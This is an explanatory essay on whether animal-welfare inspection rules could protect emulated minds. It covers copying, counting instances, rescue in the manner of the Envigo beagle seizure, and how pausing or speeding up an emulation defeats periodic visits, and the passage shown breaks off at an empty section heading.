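# Inspecting the Welfare of Emulated Minds: Where Animal Inspection Fails and What Could Replace It

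## What does an animal welfare inspection rely on, and what is an emulated mind?

In an animal welfare inspection, an official visits a laboratory, breeder or other keeper of animals to check whether the animals are treated as the law requires. The inspector walks through the building, compares the animals with the paperwork, looks at their condition and follows up on any problems. Britain has had inspectors of animal experiments since 1876, and the European Union and the United States both rely on such visits today.

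Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's functional structure closely enough to behave as that brain would. It does not yet exist for any mammal. An emulated mind is the mind such software would have if it were conscious, and it could be an animal's or a human's. The host, meaning whoever controls the computers, would have roughly the role that an animal's keeper has now. But lawmakers wrote the inspection rules without considering that a host could do things to a program that no keeper can do to a mouse, such as copying it, stopping it for a year or sending it abroad in an afternoon.

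### From a brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, gives the standard account of emulated minds. It describes scanning one brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model and running the model on a computer. In principle, engineers could do this without understanding why the brain works, as long as they had a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours.

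Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It does not show how strongly the neurons drive one another, so modellers also want recordings of neural activity made while the animal was alive.

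Both works distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which produces the right outputs but not necessarily for the same internal reasons. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal version, x(t) is the state of the brain at time t. Under inputs I, the state changes by a rule f, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain's behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no model would track one exactly for long, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting errors smaller than the brain's own noise. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. Asked about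 a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

In an emulation, x(t) is a set of numbers, and this causes most of the difficulties that emulated minds pose for an inspector. A host can write the numbers to disk as a saved state, a file from which the mind can start or restart. A computer that repeatedly applies f to the numbers is running an instance, and one file can start many instances. These are identical until their inputs or random noise differ. Rewinding a mind means restarting it from an earlier saved state, and the restarted mind keeps no trace of what happened after that state was saved. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, an article about Sandberg's views, lists copying, instant erasure, editing and bootlegging among the things that could happen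 to an emulation.

The speed at which an emulated mind runs is also adjustable. The speed factor is the subjective time that passes for the mind divided by clock time outside. Suppose each update of the model stands for a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so that ten thousand updates make one subjective second. Machines that run a million updates per second then give a speed factor of 100, and about 33 subjective days pass during an eight-hour working day outside. At a thousand updates per second, the factor is 0.1. The first mammalian emulations might well run slowly, since real-time simulation at that scale already strains memory and the links between processors, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

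### Could an emulation suffer?

Functionalists think an emulated mouse could feel pain, because on their view a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and a program that preserves the causal organisation of a mouse in pain would preserve the pain too. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a version of this view with a thought experiment in which chips that do the same job replace the neurons one at a time. It is hard to name the chip at which experience would fade while behaviour stayed the same. John Searle objected to such views that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He held that brains cause consciousness through their biology and that a program only models the process. Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, because it ties consciousness to the physical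 causal structure of the hardware, not the program it runs. Behavioural tests cannot settle the dispute, because a good emulation would behave like the animal whichever account is right.

Given this uncertainty, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, which is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies and to treat it accordingly. In a talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) suggests that if an experiment is too painful to do on a living animal, it may also be too painful to do on the emulation. The case for the principle is that needless kindness to a program wastes some effort, while mistaken indifference could mean torturing an animal, perhaps many times over. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he similarly argues that it is better to assume that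 emulated humans feel, even if doubts remain.

A virtual mouse appeals to researchers partly because they could do things to it that they would rather not do to a real one, and following the principle means giving up some of that freedom. The principle also doesn't specify how faithful a model must be for it to apply, which is an unresolved question for the partial models that exist now. But anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to give emulated mice the protections that living laboratory mice have, including inspection.

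### What researchers had emulated by late 2026

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring in around ten separate datasets, but no one has finished an emulation of it. The best recordings cover roughly half of its nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the recent BAAIWorm model with basic sensory integration and a realistic zigzag crawl. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, can show basic locomotion, but learning and the navigation of chemical and temperature gradients remain goals.

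Most of the recent news is about fruit flies. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Simulating a brain's activity also requires a model that runs on such a map. The best-known one, by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, uses an earlier map of a female brain and covers more than 127,400 neurons. It treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Its one free parameter is a global synaptic strength, which the team set so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 hertz drove a particular feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that the model was right in 91% of 164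 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming.

That is impressive for a single tuned number. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the start-up Eon Systems says it has since gone further, connecting a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body in a physics simulator and producing several behaviours. Eon's own account, in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, lists the Shiu model among the emulation's foundations and puts that model's accuracy at 95%, so the emulation probably has the same omissions as the model. The model's neurons do nothing until someone stimulates them, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out the direct electrical junctions between neurons and nearly all of the chemical signalling that shifts a brain from one mood or state to another. The missing chemical signalling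 matters most for welfare, because hunger, fear and distress in animals depend heavily on it. "Full brain" is a fair description of the number of neurons, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the emulation does what a fly's brain does.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 420 times as many as the new fly map contains. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole, and current projects aim for 2 to 3%. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a larger simulation, a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses that runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders used the Allen Institute's general databases of cell types and connections, so the model reproduces no particular mouse, and it covers only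 the cortex. They hope to use it to study seizures and Alzheimer's disease. If the model ever became a complete and faithful emulation of a mouse, the principle of analogy would require a justification for a seizure experiment.

Estimates of how long that will take are guesses, but they have been getting shorter. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a 2023 Wellcome Trust study put the cost of proofreading alone for a mouse connectome at 7 to 21 billion dollars and the time for the whole job at up to 17 years. He now thinks it could be done in about five years for about 100 million dollars, thanks to cheaper microscopy and better tracing software. Eon says it will emulate a mouse within two years, which would require the map, the missing physiology and the validation all to be ready by then. Zanichelli and colleagues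 doubt that any foreseeable method can record from all of a mouse's neurons at once. The emulation's builders would therefore have to infer much of what the neurons do from their structure, and nobody has yet shown that this works even in a worm.

Computing power is the smaller obstacle. The same report estimates that a mouse-sized model with simplified neurons needs one to two terabytes of memory, the combined capacity of four to seven of the largest current AI chips.

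The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that one is a few decades away. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new effort to train a model of the human brain on five years of data, though its feasibility is in question. A model that learns from measurements in this way may be closer to a simulation, in the sense above, than to an emulation of any particular person.

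### The inspection in law

In Europe, the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) sets rules for laboratory animals that apply well before any inspector visits. Under Article 20, every breeder, supplier and user must be authorised by and registered with the national authority, and the authorisation names the person responsible for compliance. The authorisation must be renewed if the establishment changes significantly in a way that could harm the animals' welfare. Articles 25 and 26 also require a designated veterinarian and an internal animal-welfare body, so that someone on site is watching between visits.

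An inspection also relies on records. Article 30 requires each establishment to record how many animals of each species it has bred, acquired, supplied, used, released or rehomed, where they came from and who received them. It must also record how many died or were killed, with the cause of death where known. It must keep these records for at least five years and show them to the authority on request. Each dog, cat and non-human primate must also have an individual history file that follows it for as long as it remains in the system (Article 31) and a permanent identification mark, normally from weaning at the latest (Article 32).

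Article 34 of the directive requires national authorities to inspect at least a third of users each year, and every breeder, supplier and user of primates at least annually. They choose whom to visit using a risk analysis based on the number and species of animals, the establishment's compliance record, its projects and any sign of trouble. An "appropriate proportion" of inspections must be unannounced, but the directive gives no figure. According to Research Professional News, the European Commission found that about 40% of inspections on average were unannounced, and that some countries missed the one-third target.

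In the United States, section 2146 of the Animal Welfare Act requires the Secretary of Agriculture to inspect each research facility at least once a year and to return until the facility has corrected every deficiency. Inspectors have access to the facilities, the animals and the records, and the Secretary must make rules that let them confiscate or humanely destroy a suffering animal. The Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, describes its inspections as unannounced. The U.S. Code also requires a committee at each facility to inspect all animal study areas at least twice a year and to review painful practices and the condition of the animals. These powers are considerable, though critics regard enforcement as weak.

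Neither law covers an emulation as it stands. The directive applies to live non-human vertebrates and to cephalopods, which were included because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010). The *Animal Welfare Act* defines animals more narrowly, excluding rats, mice and birds bred for research. By strict analogy, an emulated laboratory mouse would therefore be protected in Europe but not under the American Act, which doesn't protect the living mouse either. Lawmakers could close that gap with a new definition, but it is less clear whether an inspector could then do anything useful, because inspections depend on facts about animals that lawmakers never needed to spell out.

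### What a visit depends on

Most obviously, an inspection relies on a known place. The authorisation applies to a particular establishment, and the one-third quota requires a list of establishments. A colony of mice is fairly easy to find because it needs food, ventilation and staff, and it smells, but a mouse emulation that fits on a handful of chips would look like any other server. American law already makes an exception for some places that are hard to reach. The Secretary may exempt a study area from the committee's inspection if the animals live in their natural environment and access is prohibitively difficult.

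Inside the building, the inspector expects to find individual animals that can be counted. Article 30 requires the number of animals to be recorded, and a mark can identify a dog because the dog has one body and remains one dog. Confiscation depends on this too, because taking the animal away leaves the keeper without it.

The rules also rely on animals living continuously, at the same rate as the inspector. A laboratory mouse lives two to three years, so a user inspected every third year can breed, use and kill a mouse that no inspector ever sees. The system allows this because each visit samples how the user usually treats its animals. The mice present that day live much as last month's mice did, and a keeper who learns that an inspector has arrived cannot undo weeks of underfeeding.

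Animal inspection also relies on a visible body. A committee that reviews "the condition of animals" looks at coats, weight, wounds, posture and movement, and a veterinarian knows what these mean in each species. An emulation may have a virtual body, a crude one or none, and reading its internal states instead is a separate, unsolved problem.

Harm to an animal also tends to leave lasting traces. Injuries scar, chronic stress changes behaviour, and a death leaves a carcass and one fewer animal in the count. An inspector who arrives in June can therefore learn something about April, and can look for false entries in the written records by comparing them with the animals in the room.

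The last assumption is that the animal is in one territory under one authority. A cage is in one country at a time, and that country's officials can enter the building, demand the files and seize the animal. When the Commission checks on national inspectorates under Article 35, it too works through the member state where the check takes place. A saved state can be sent across a border over a network connection, while moving a colony of primates takes crates, permits and a vehicle.

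## How can an inspector count or rescue minds that can be copied?

Inspectors keep track of animals by linking each one to a number and a place. eCFR's *Identification of Animals* requires American breeders to put a numbered tag on every dog's collar or tattoo the dog. "No tag number shall be used to identify more than one animal", and a dealer may not reuse a number within five years. A dealer who can't find a lost tag must replace it and record the new number. When a dog dies, the dealer must remove the tag and keep it for a year or until an official asks for it. Every number should therefore lead either to one dog or to a stored tag. Europe has a similar system for cattle. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2035* (2019), national authorities keep a database with each animal's identification code and the registration number of each establishment that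 keeps cattle.

The American rules are looser where little can go wrong. For example, unweaned puppies need no tag while they stay with a marked mother. This exemption is safe because a dog is in one kennel at a time and takes about nine weeks to produce a litter, so a count made on Monday is still nearly right on Friday.

### Headcounts, marks and theft

Neither limit applies to an emulated mouse. Suppose its saved state takes up one terabyte, the low end of Zanichelli and colleagues' memory estimate for a mouse-sized model. A link of 100 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, can copy that file in about 80 seconds. If every copy is then copied at the same speed, the number of files doubles each time, and one mouse becomes 1,024 in under 14 minutes. Running them all at once would take thousands of AI chips, so hardware limits the number of running instances much more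 than the number of files. Instances can be stopped in seconds, so a host running a thousand when an inspector arrives could be down to ten before the inspector reaches the machine room.

A single headcount would therefore be of little use. An inspector would want to know how many instances are running, how many have run since the last visit and how many saved states the host holds. A saved state presumably has no experiences, but the register should include it because the host can start any number of minds from it.

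Marking runs into a different problem, because copying an emulation's file also copies any identification number the host has written into it. Officials could instead issue a number to each instance and keep it outside the file, which would work if hosts were honest. But while an inspector can see that a dog has no tag, they can't see an instance that the host never reported. A deleted instance also leaves no tag behind, and the host can hand over a record of the deletion while keeping a copy of the mind.

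An emulated animal can be copied, so the history file that the European Union requires for each dog, cat and primate would have to become a family tree. Copying emulated humans would also affect rights and duties. In Live Science, Sandberg asks whether a contract binds both copies of a person who signed it, what happens to marriages, and whether every copy is liable for what the person did before being copied.

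Copying also makes theft harder to notice. Another eCFR rule lets police search a dealer's premises for a missing animal, provided they first hand over a written description of it and its owner's name and address. This depends on an owner noticing that the animal is gone, but someone who steals a copy of an emulated mind leaves the original in place. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that emulated minds could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". The copied mind couldn't detect the theft, since saving its state need not change it. Other people probably could, because moving terabytes shows up on a network and running the copy takes chips and power. But someone would have to be watching for those signs already, since no owner would have reported anything missing.

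Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that software piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a mind.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan and copy a brain, since the no-cloning theorem rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. He regards the question as open. Such a limit might prevent anyone from making a faithful emulation, but it would not protect an emulation already running on an ordinary computer from being copied, because ordinary computers can copy their data perfectly.

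### Does a second identical run add a second subject?

If an inspector finds a thousand identical instances of a mouse in pain, whether the register should show a thousand victims or one depends on a philosophical dispute. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) names the two positions Duplication and Unification. Duplication is the view that two brains in identical conscious states have two streams of experience. Unification is the view that they share one stream, and the second brain is only a spare physical basis for it.

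Bostrom defends Duplication mainly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. Even putting a healthy brain into agony would be harmless if exactly the same agony already existed somewhere. Bostrom adds that if the universe is infinite, as he thought the evidence suggested, chance produces every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain.

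Bostrom also makes an argument about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation and get the wrong answer by fluke. We can trust our own reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if identical experiences are a single experience, as Unification holds, each possible reading occurs exactly once, and the right answer is no more common than the wrong one. He allows that a defender of Unification might block these conclusions some other way, but expects that to be less natural than accepting Duplication.

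The only explicit defender of this view that Bostrom found was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with identical inputs. Surgeons swap one small part at a time until all the matter has changed places. You don't seem to move across the table at any step, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that at every stage there are still two lumps of brain matter, each supporting an experience.

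The harder problem is deciding when one mind becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a program that he assumes would be conscious. Engineers split every wire lengthwise, slide insulation into the gap and move the halves apart, leaving two computers running the same program. Imagining a line down the middle of a wire changes nothing, and neither does moving halves that are already insulated, so the second stream of consciousness must begin when the insulation goes in. Before that, current blocked in one half of a wire could flow through the other. Afterwards, the halves would respond separately to different inputs, even if they never receive any.

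Engineers sometimes run one calculation on two machines so that a fault in either does no damage. In the version of Bostrom's test with paired components, duplicating each logic gate and rejoining the paths straight afterwards doesn't create a second mind, because a single gate is far too simple to support an experience. If the paths stay separate for longer, at some point one of the separate stretches is enough for an experience of its own. A host that runs each emulated mouse on two machines may therefore have one mouse or two per pair, depending on how the machines pool their results, and an inspector can't find out which by counting machines. Bostrom also considers insulation that lets signals through at random, and he argues that some such systems contain a fractional number of experiences, which animal registers have no way to record.

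In their later list, Bostrom and Shulman accept that two independent runs of a program, whether on one computer or two, produce twice as much experience as one run, other things being equal. They add that the amount may also depend on how often a subject repeats an experience, how long it lasts subjectively and how unambiguously the machine implements the computation. No inspector could measure two further candidates, the weight of a quantum branch and the weights that some theories of anthropic reasoning give to moments of observation.

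Copies, repetitions and duration at least lend themselves to arithmetic. If instance i runs for clock time tᵢ at a speed factor sᵢ, a host's total is

T = s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + sₙtₙ

Three instances that run for eight hours at a speed factor of 100 have 2,400 subjective hours in total, while ten instances that run for the same eight hours at a factor of 0.1 have eight subjective hours. A headcount would make the host with ten instances look more than three times as large, although it produced only a three-hundredth of the experience. T, the total subjective time, measures only the amount of experience, so an inspector would still have to find out how bad it was.

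Simple addition looks less attractive when the lives are good. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines programmers who can scan the brains of dying 21-year-olds and give them emulated lives. They could run one woman, Alice, through the same life N times, or give N different people one life each. Every life is equally good, none affects the outside world, and all of Alice's runs use the same random numbers, so they are identical. If each life has value V, both options are worth NV by simple addition. One scan costs less than N scans, so the programmers should run Alice's life N times.

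Kent finds this hard to accept. He thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices would be less good to have created than one with a billion different people. He calls the view that repeats are worth less than different lives replication inferiority, and the view that they add nothing replication futility. Someone could believe in replication futility because they think repetition has no value, even if each run has its own stream of experience, or because they deny that there are separate streams. In support of that denial, Kent observes that we can regard any computer as several parallel ones by imagining each wire divided. Bostrom's insulation test is a fairly good reply, because imagining a wire divided doesn't make its halves independent. But his fractional cases suggest that the boundary between one stream and several isn't sharp.

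The main problem with applying Kent's argument to welfare inspection is that it concerns good lives. He stipulates that V is positive, and his reasons depend on it. One reason is fairness: it seems unjust to give Alice N lives when N people could have had one each. But fairness gives no reason to treat repeated torture as less bad. A thousand sessions inflicted on copies of one mouse don't seem less bad because a thousand different mice were spared, and it is hard to see why the thousandth should hurt less than the first. Someone could still appeal to Unification, but would then have to accept, in Bostrom's case, that creating a copy in agony does no harm.

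### What a register would have to record

If Duplication is right, the register needs an entry for every independent run. Unification would allow one entry for all identical runs, but whether a painful experiment in Lyon added any suffering would then depend on whether someone had already run exactly the same one in Osaka, and no inspectorate could find that out.

Under replication inferiority, copies would count for less, but Kent shows that it is hard to say how much less. If identical lives add little value, then lives that differ only by one briefly miscoloured pixel should add little too. He sketches what a rule would need. It would need a distance d(L, L′) between two lives such that whenever d(L, L′) is below some small ε, their values differ by less than δ(ε), which shrinks to zero as ε does. It would also need a function that gives the value of a whole set of lives. Nobody has either,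 and Kent points out that the same reasoning might apply to worker ants, cows and sheep. He warns strongly against using it to rank groups of people. In a regulation, it would let a host claim that its mice were so alike that each additional one hardly counted.

It seems safest to count every run and record which saved state it came from, its inputs and random numbers, when it started and stopped, and its speed factor. If philosophers later decide that exact duplicates add nothing, officials can merge the entries, but they could not recover separate runs if the register had merged them from the start. The choice may also matter less often than it seems. A laboratory that starts a hundred instances from one state would usually do so to give them different drugs or doses, and after that they are no longer duplicates in any useful sense.

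Hosts will have reasons to exploit any rule. A fee for each instance would tempt them to report too few, while benefits tied to entries might lead them to report or create too many. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power, so that nobody gains by making them. They are discussing minds that could vote, but a public subsidy for looking after rescued mice would create a similar temptation.

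### What the Envigo rescue achieved

Counting matters partly because inspectors sometimes have to take animals away. Under the ordinary federal procedure in the United States, an official who finds an animal suffering must first make a reasonable effort to notify the keeper and ask for better care or euthanasia. If the keeper refuses and the animal's health is in danger, the official may confiscate it and place it elsewhere or have it put down at the keeper's expense. Losing a licence does not by itself remove the animals from the keeper. The Animal Legal Defense Fund (2016), a campaign group, petitioned the Department of Agriculture to make confiscation part of revoking a licence, because animals could otherwise remain in poor conditions.

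In 2022 the authorities went much further with Envigo, a company that bred beagles for research in Cumberland County, Virginia. According to National Geographic, inspectors recorded more than 70 welfare violations in four visits between July 2021 and March 2022. They found that Envigo had left 13 nursing mothers without food for 42 hours to reduce their milk while it weaned their 78 puppies. Todd Kim, the assistant attorney general responsible for the case, later described overcrowded, dirty kennels and euthanasia without proper sedation.

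Federal agents began searching Envigo's beagle-breeding site on 18 May 2022. They found nearly 450 animals in acute distress, according to Associated Press' *Company that bred beagles for research pleads guilty to neglect* (2024). The Justice Department obtained a restraining order three days later. In July a court approved a plan to remove the dogs within 60 days, and Envigo agreed to surrender them all to the Humane Society of the United States. It also accepted a permanent ban on any activity at the site that needs an Animal Welfare Act licence. Axios' *Envigo beagles have been rescued, and many found homes in Virginia* (2022) reports that the last 312 dogs left on 1 September and that more than 120 shelters and rescue groups in 29 states took part.

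Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society, counts 3,776 beagles, while the Justice Department reports over 4,000. The dogs found in distress in May might explain some of the gap, but the department also used the 4,000 figure for the dogs still on site in July. Published totals can differ by more than 200 even for dogs in kennels.

Two years later, in June 2024, Envigo RMS pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Animal Welfare Act, a misdemeanour according to E&E News' *Dog breeder that surrendered 4,000 beagles agrees to pay $35M*. The Justice Department's *Animal Breeder Pleads Guilty to Animal Welfare and Pollution Crimes* reports that a related company pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Water Act. Lynch reported for Reuters that the fines totalled 22 million dollars, including a record 11 million for animal welfare, with 13.5 million in other payments. The Justice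 Department's *Animal Breeder Sentenced in Animal Welfare and Water Pollution Crimes* reports that the sentence added at least three years' probation and a compliance monitor paid for by Envigo. The plea deal also bars Envigo RMS and its parent company, Inotiv, from breeding or selling dogs, according to the Associated Press.

The removal mattered much more to the dogs than the fine did. Once a beagle was in a shelter in another state, Envigo could do nothing more to it, and the company had no copy of it.

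### Taking a mind away from its host

Suppose officials catch a host tormenting an emulated mouse and leave with a copy of its saved state. The instance on the host's machines goes on suffering. If the officials use the file to start another mouse in pleasant surroundings, they add a contented mouse without reducing the number in pain. Seizing the computers would be better because it stops whatever is running on them, but a host with ordinary backup habits also keeps copies in a second building or with another company.

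Officials could in principle rescue an emulated mind by stopping every instance, saving its state, destroying all other copies and only then restarting the mind with a better host. Bostrom and Shulman think that a move from one computer to another can preserve what matters in survival, and on that view the mouse that wakes up elsewhere is the one that suffered. But officials can't be sure they have destroyed every other copy. In Cumberland County, they could look at the empty kennels. A search of a data centre can find a forbidden file, but it can't establish that no copy exists elsewhere.

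It matters a good deal if a rescue leaves even one copy behind. Kent discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a machine that destroys a person and builds two replicas. Parfit thought this about as good as ordinary survival, since "Two does not equal zero." That is some comfort if both replicas live well. But if one wakes up in a sanctuary and the other with the abuser, a mind that knew it was about to be copied would have as much reason to dread the outcome as to welcome it.

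The Envigo timetable would also be far too generous. Asking a host to fix the problems first gives it time to copy the victims, and 60 days would be enough to send copies anywhere. Officials would need to arrive without warning and stop all copying first. A court could then forbid the host, and anyone who obtained the files from it, to run the mind again. Courts already handle leaked medical records in roughly this way, prohibiting the use of copies they can't retrieve and punishing people who ignore the order.

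Preserving evidence can conflict with protecting the victim, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with animals. An official can photograph a starving dog and then feed it. With an emulated mind, the best evidence is likely to be a state saved during the mistreatment, because it contains the distress. Computer crime investigators normally copy a disk and examine the copy, so that nobody can accuse them of altering the original. Here that would mean copying the victim, and the defence might want another copy for its own expert. If the experts can't settle the question from the stored numbers, one of them may ask to run the file, which would inflict the pain again if Duplication is true.

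Courts could reduce the problem by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. This is a short number computed from the file that can later show nobody has changed it, and it contains no mind. A single custodian could hold the state under seal and let both sides' experts examine it on site without running it. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to private hardware, report any crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. They designed it to protect privacy, but it could also spare investigators from taking a copy away. However, the court would then have only the inspector's report, and a defendant could reasonably ask to see more. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing the inspector's source code, which would let a defendant check how the inspector works, but the evidence would still not include the victim's state.

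### Deletion, storage and transfer

After seizing a mind, officials have to decide what to do with it, and deletion is the cheapest choice. If the instance has already stopped, deletion causes no further pain, and American law already allows the euthanasia of confiscated animals. The objection is that deletion kills the victim it is meant to help. Killing an emulated human without consent would be unacceptable, and Bostrom and Shulman count murder among the wrongs that could happen unseen inside a computer. Deletion also destroys evidence, which may benefit the host. It is easiest to defend when the instance is an inactive duplicate of a mind that is safe elsewhere, since on most views little is then lost.

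Storing minds keeps more options open. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) quotes Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to save the final states of advanced AI systems so that people could later revive them and give them better lives. They suggest that spending around 0.1% of a system's budget on this might be reasonable. The proposal fits emulations at least as well, because a saved state is what a host would need to keep. Storage would also be cheap. Saved states for 3,776 mice, at two terabytes each, would fill about 7.6 petabytes, or a few hundred large disks.

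Storage doesn't guarantee that anyone will ever restart the mind. A Gizmodo article describes indefinite storage as one of the unsettled questions about emulations, and a mouse that stays on a disk forever is hard to tell from a dead one. An archive of minds could also be stolen. And if officials saved a mouse during a seizure, the seizure will continue when the mouse is restarted unless someone edits its state first.

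Transfer to a better host comes closest to what happened to the beagles. Forethought describes a "retirement" option in which a system keeps running in pleasant circumstances, perhaps slowly to save on computation. A confiscated beagle might live another ten or fifteen years, but an emulation need never die of old age, so making the old host cover its upkeep could mean paying indefinitely. Courts would probably have to order a fixed sum instead. They would also have to decide whether a sanctuary that takes in a thousand near-identical mice must run them all. Kent's replication inferiority is most plausible when the lives are good, as they would be here, and it suggests running a few and storing the rest.

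Transfer can also increase the number of people able to harm an emulated mind, because every host that has held it may have kept a copy. Chomanski starts from a definition on which a mind is vulnerable to someone when it needs something that only that person can supply and that they are free to withhold. On that definition, having several independent possible hosts makes a mind less vulnerable. This works well for a dog, which leaves its old owner behind, but an emulated mind may remain exposed to every host it has had.

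This makes measures like those taken against Envigo itself more important for emulated minds than they were for the beagles. A ban on running the mind, a monitor in the building and a heavy fine would still apply to a host after the officials had left. Protection would have to depend mostly on these measures, because a host that had kept a single file could have a thousand emulated mice again in a quarter of an hour.

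## What does a visit reveal if a mind can be paused, sped up or rewound?

Infrequent visits can work for living mice because time passes at the same rate for the mice and the inspector, and the mice carry traces of what has happened to them. But the host of an emulated mind can pause it for the length of a visit. The host can also run it fast enough to fit a long episode between two visits, then rewind it to remove the effects.

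### Pausing during the visit

To pause an emulated mind, a host stops updating the numbers that make up its state and keeps them in memory or on disk. When the updates resume, the mind continues from the same point and can't detect the gap unless it can see an outside clock. A host running a hundred mice in pain could therefore pause them when an inspector arrived and resume them after the inspector left. The inspector could correctly report that no mouse suffered during the visit. The keeper of a living colony would have to anaesthetise the mice to get the same result, which would take time, and the inspector would ask why they were unconscious.

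The pause itself may not harm the mice. Bostrom and Shulman think that a person can survive as an emulation much as a patient survives a coma. The comparison suits a pause even better, since the mind that resumes is exactly the one that stopped. If a host pauses a mouse halfway through a painful procedure, the pain presumably stops and later continues as if nothing had happened. But a pause can make a mind miss what happens in the outside world. A human emulation paused for a year misses a year of her children's lives and perhaps a court date, while a mouse whose virtual cage is paused too misses nothing it could notice.

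Deleting a mind is more serious than pausing it. Sandberg told Live Science that he once switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided it was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing by walking across the floor, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. His network was gone, whereas a paused mind can be recovered as long as someone keeps the file and is willing to run it. A law could therefore allow short pauses if the host records them and restarts the mind by a set date. Officials should also have the power to pause minds. An order to pause everything on a host's machines could stop the suffering within seconds without killing anyone, which an inspector usually can't do for a living mouse in pain.

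### A year of mistreatment in under nine hours

Suppose a host mistreats an emulated mouse for S subjective years at a speed factor k, so that the episode takes S/k years of clock time. Inspectors arrive unannounced at random moments, λ times a year on average, and each visit is short enough to treat as an instant. The number of visits that fall within the episode then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for random arrivals, with an average of λS/k. The chance that none does is exp(−λS/k), so the chance that at least one does is

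P = 1 − exp(−λS/k)

Suppose a mind is mistreated for one subjective year and inspectors visit every three years, which is roughly the European minimum for laboratories that use animals. If the mind runs at normal speed (k = 1), the probability P that a visit falls during the mistreatment is about 28%. At k = 1,000, the mistreatment lasts 8.76 hours, so the host could fit it into one night while the staff are at home, and P drops to about 0.033%, or one in 3,000.

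| Average frequency of visits | P at k = 1 | P at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One every three years | 28% | 0.033% |
| One a year | 63% | 0.10% |
| One a month | over 99.9% | 1.2% |
| One a day | over 99.9% | 31% |

More frequent visits raise P, but a host can cancel any increase by running the mind faster by the same factor, because P depends on λ and k only through their ratio. A 95% chance of arriving during the episode takes three visits a year at k = 1 and about 3,000 a year at k = 1,000, which is more than eight a day and some 9,000 times the European minimum. At k = 1,000,000, the whole subjective year would take 32 seconds of real time.

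Monitoring on the machine could close the gap because it can run at the same pace as the mind. Suppose a program checks the mind at random points, μ times per *subjective* year. The chance that at least one check falls within the episode is 1 − exp(−μS), which does not depend on k. With continuous monitoring, no episode would fall between checks, however short it was. The program would still have to recognise mistreatment, and officials would need some assurance that the host had not switched it off or left things out of its records.

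Real visits last hours, which helps the inspector a little. If each visit lasts d years, the average number that overlap the episode becomes λ(S/k + d), and eight-hour visits raise P at k = 1,000 to about 0.064%. A host who can pause everything when the inspector arrives removes that gain. Announced visits fail at any speed, because a host who knows the date can schedule the mistreatment around it. About 40% of European inspections are unannounced, and if only those count, P at k = 1 falls from 28% to about 12%.

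### How fast emulations could run

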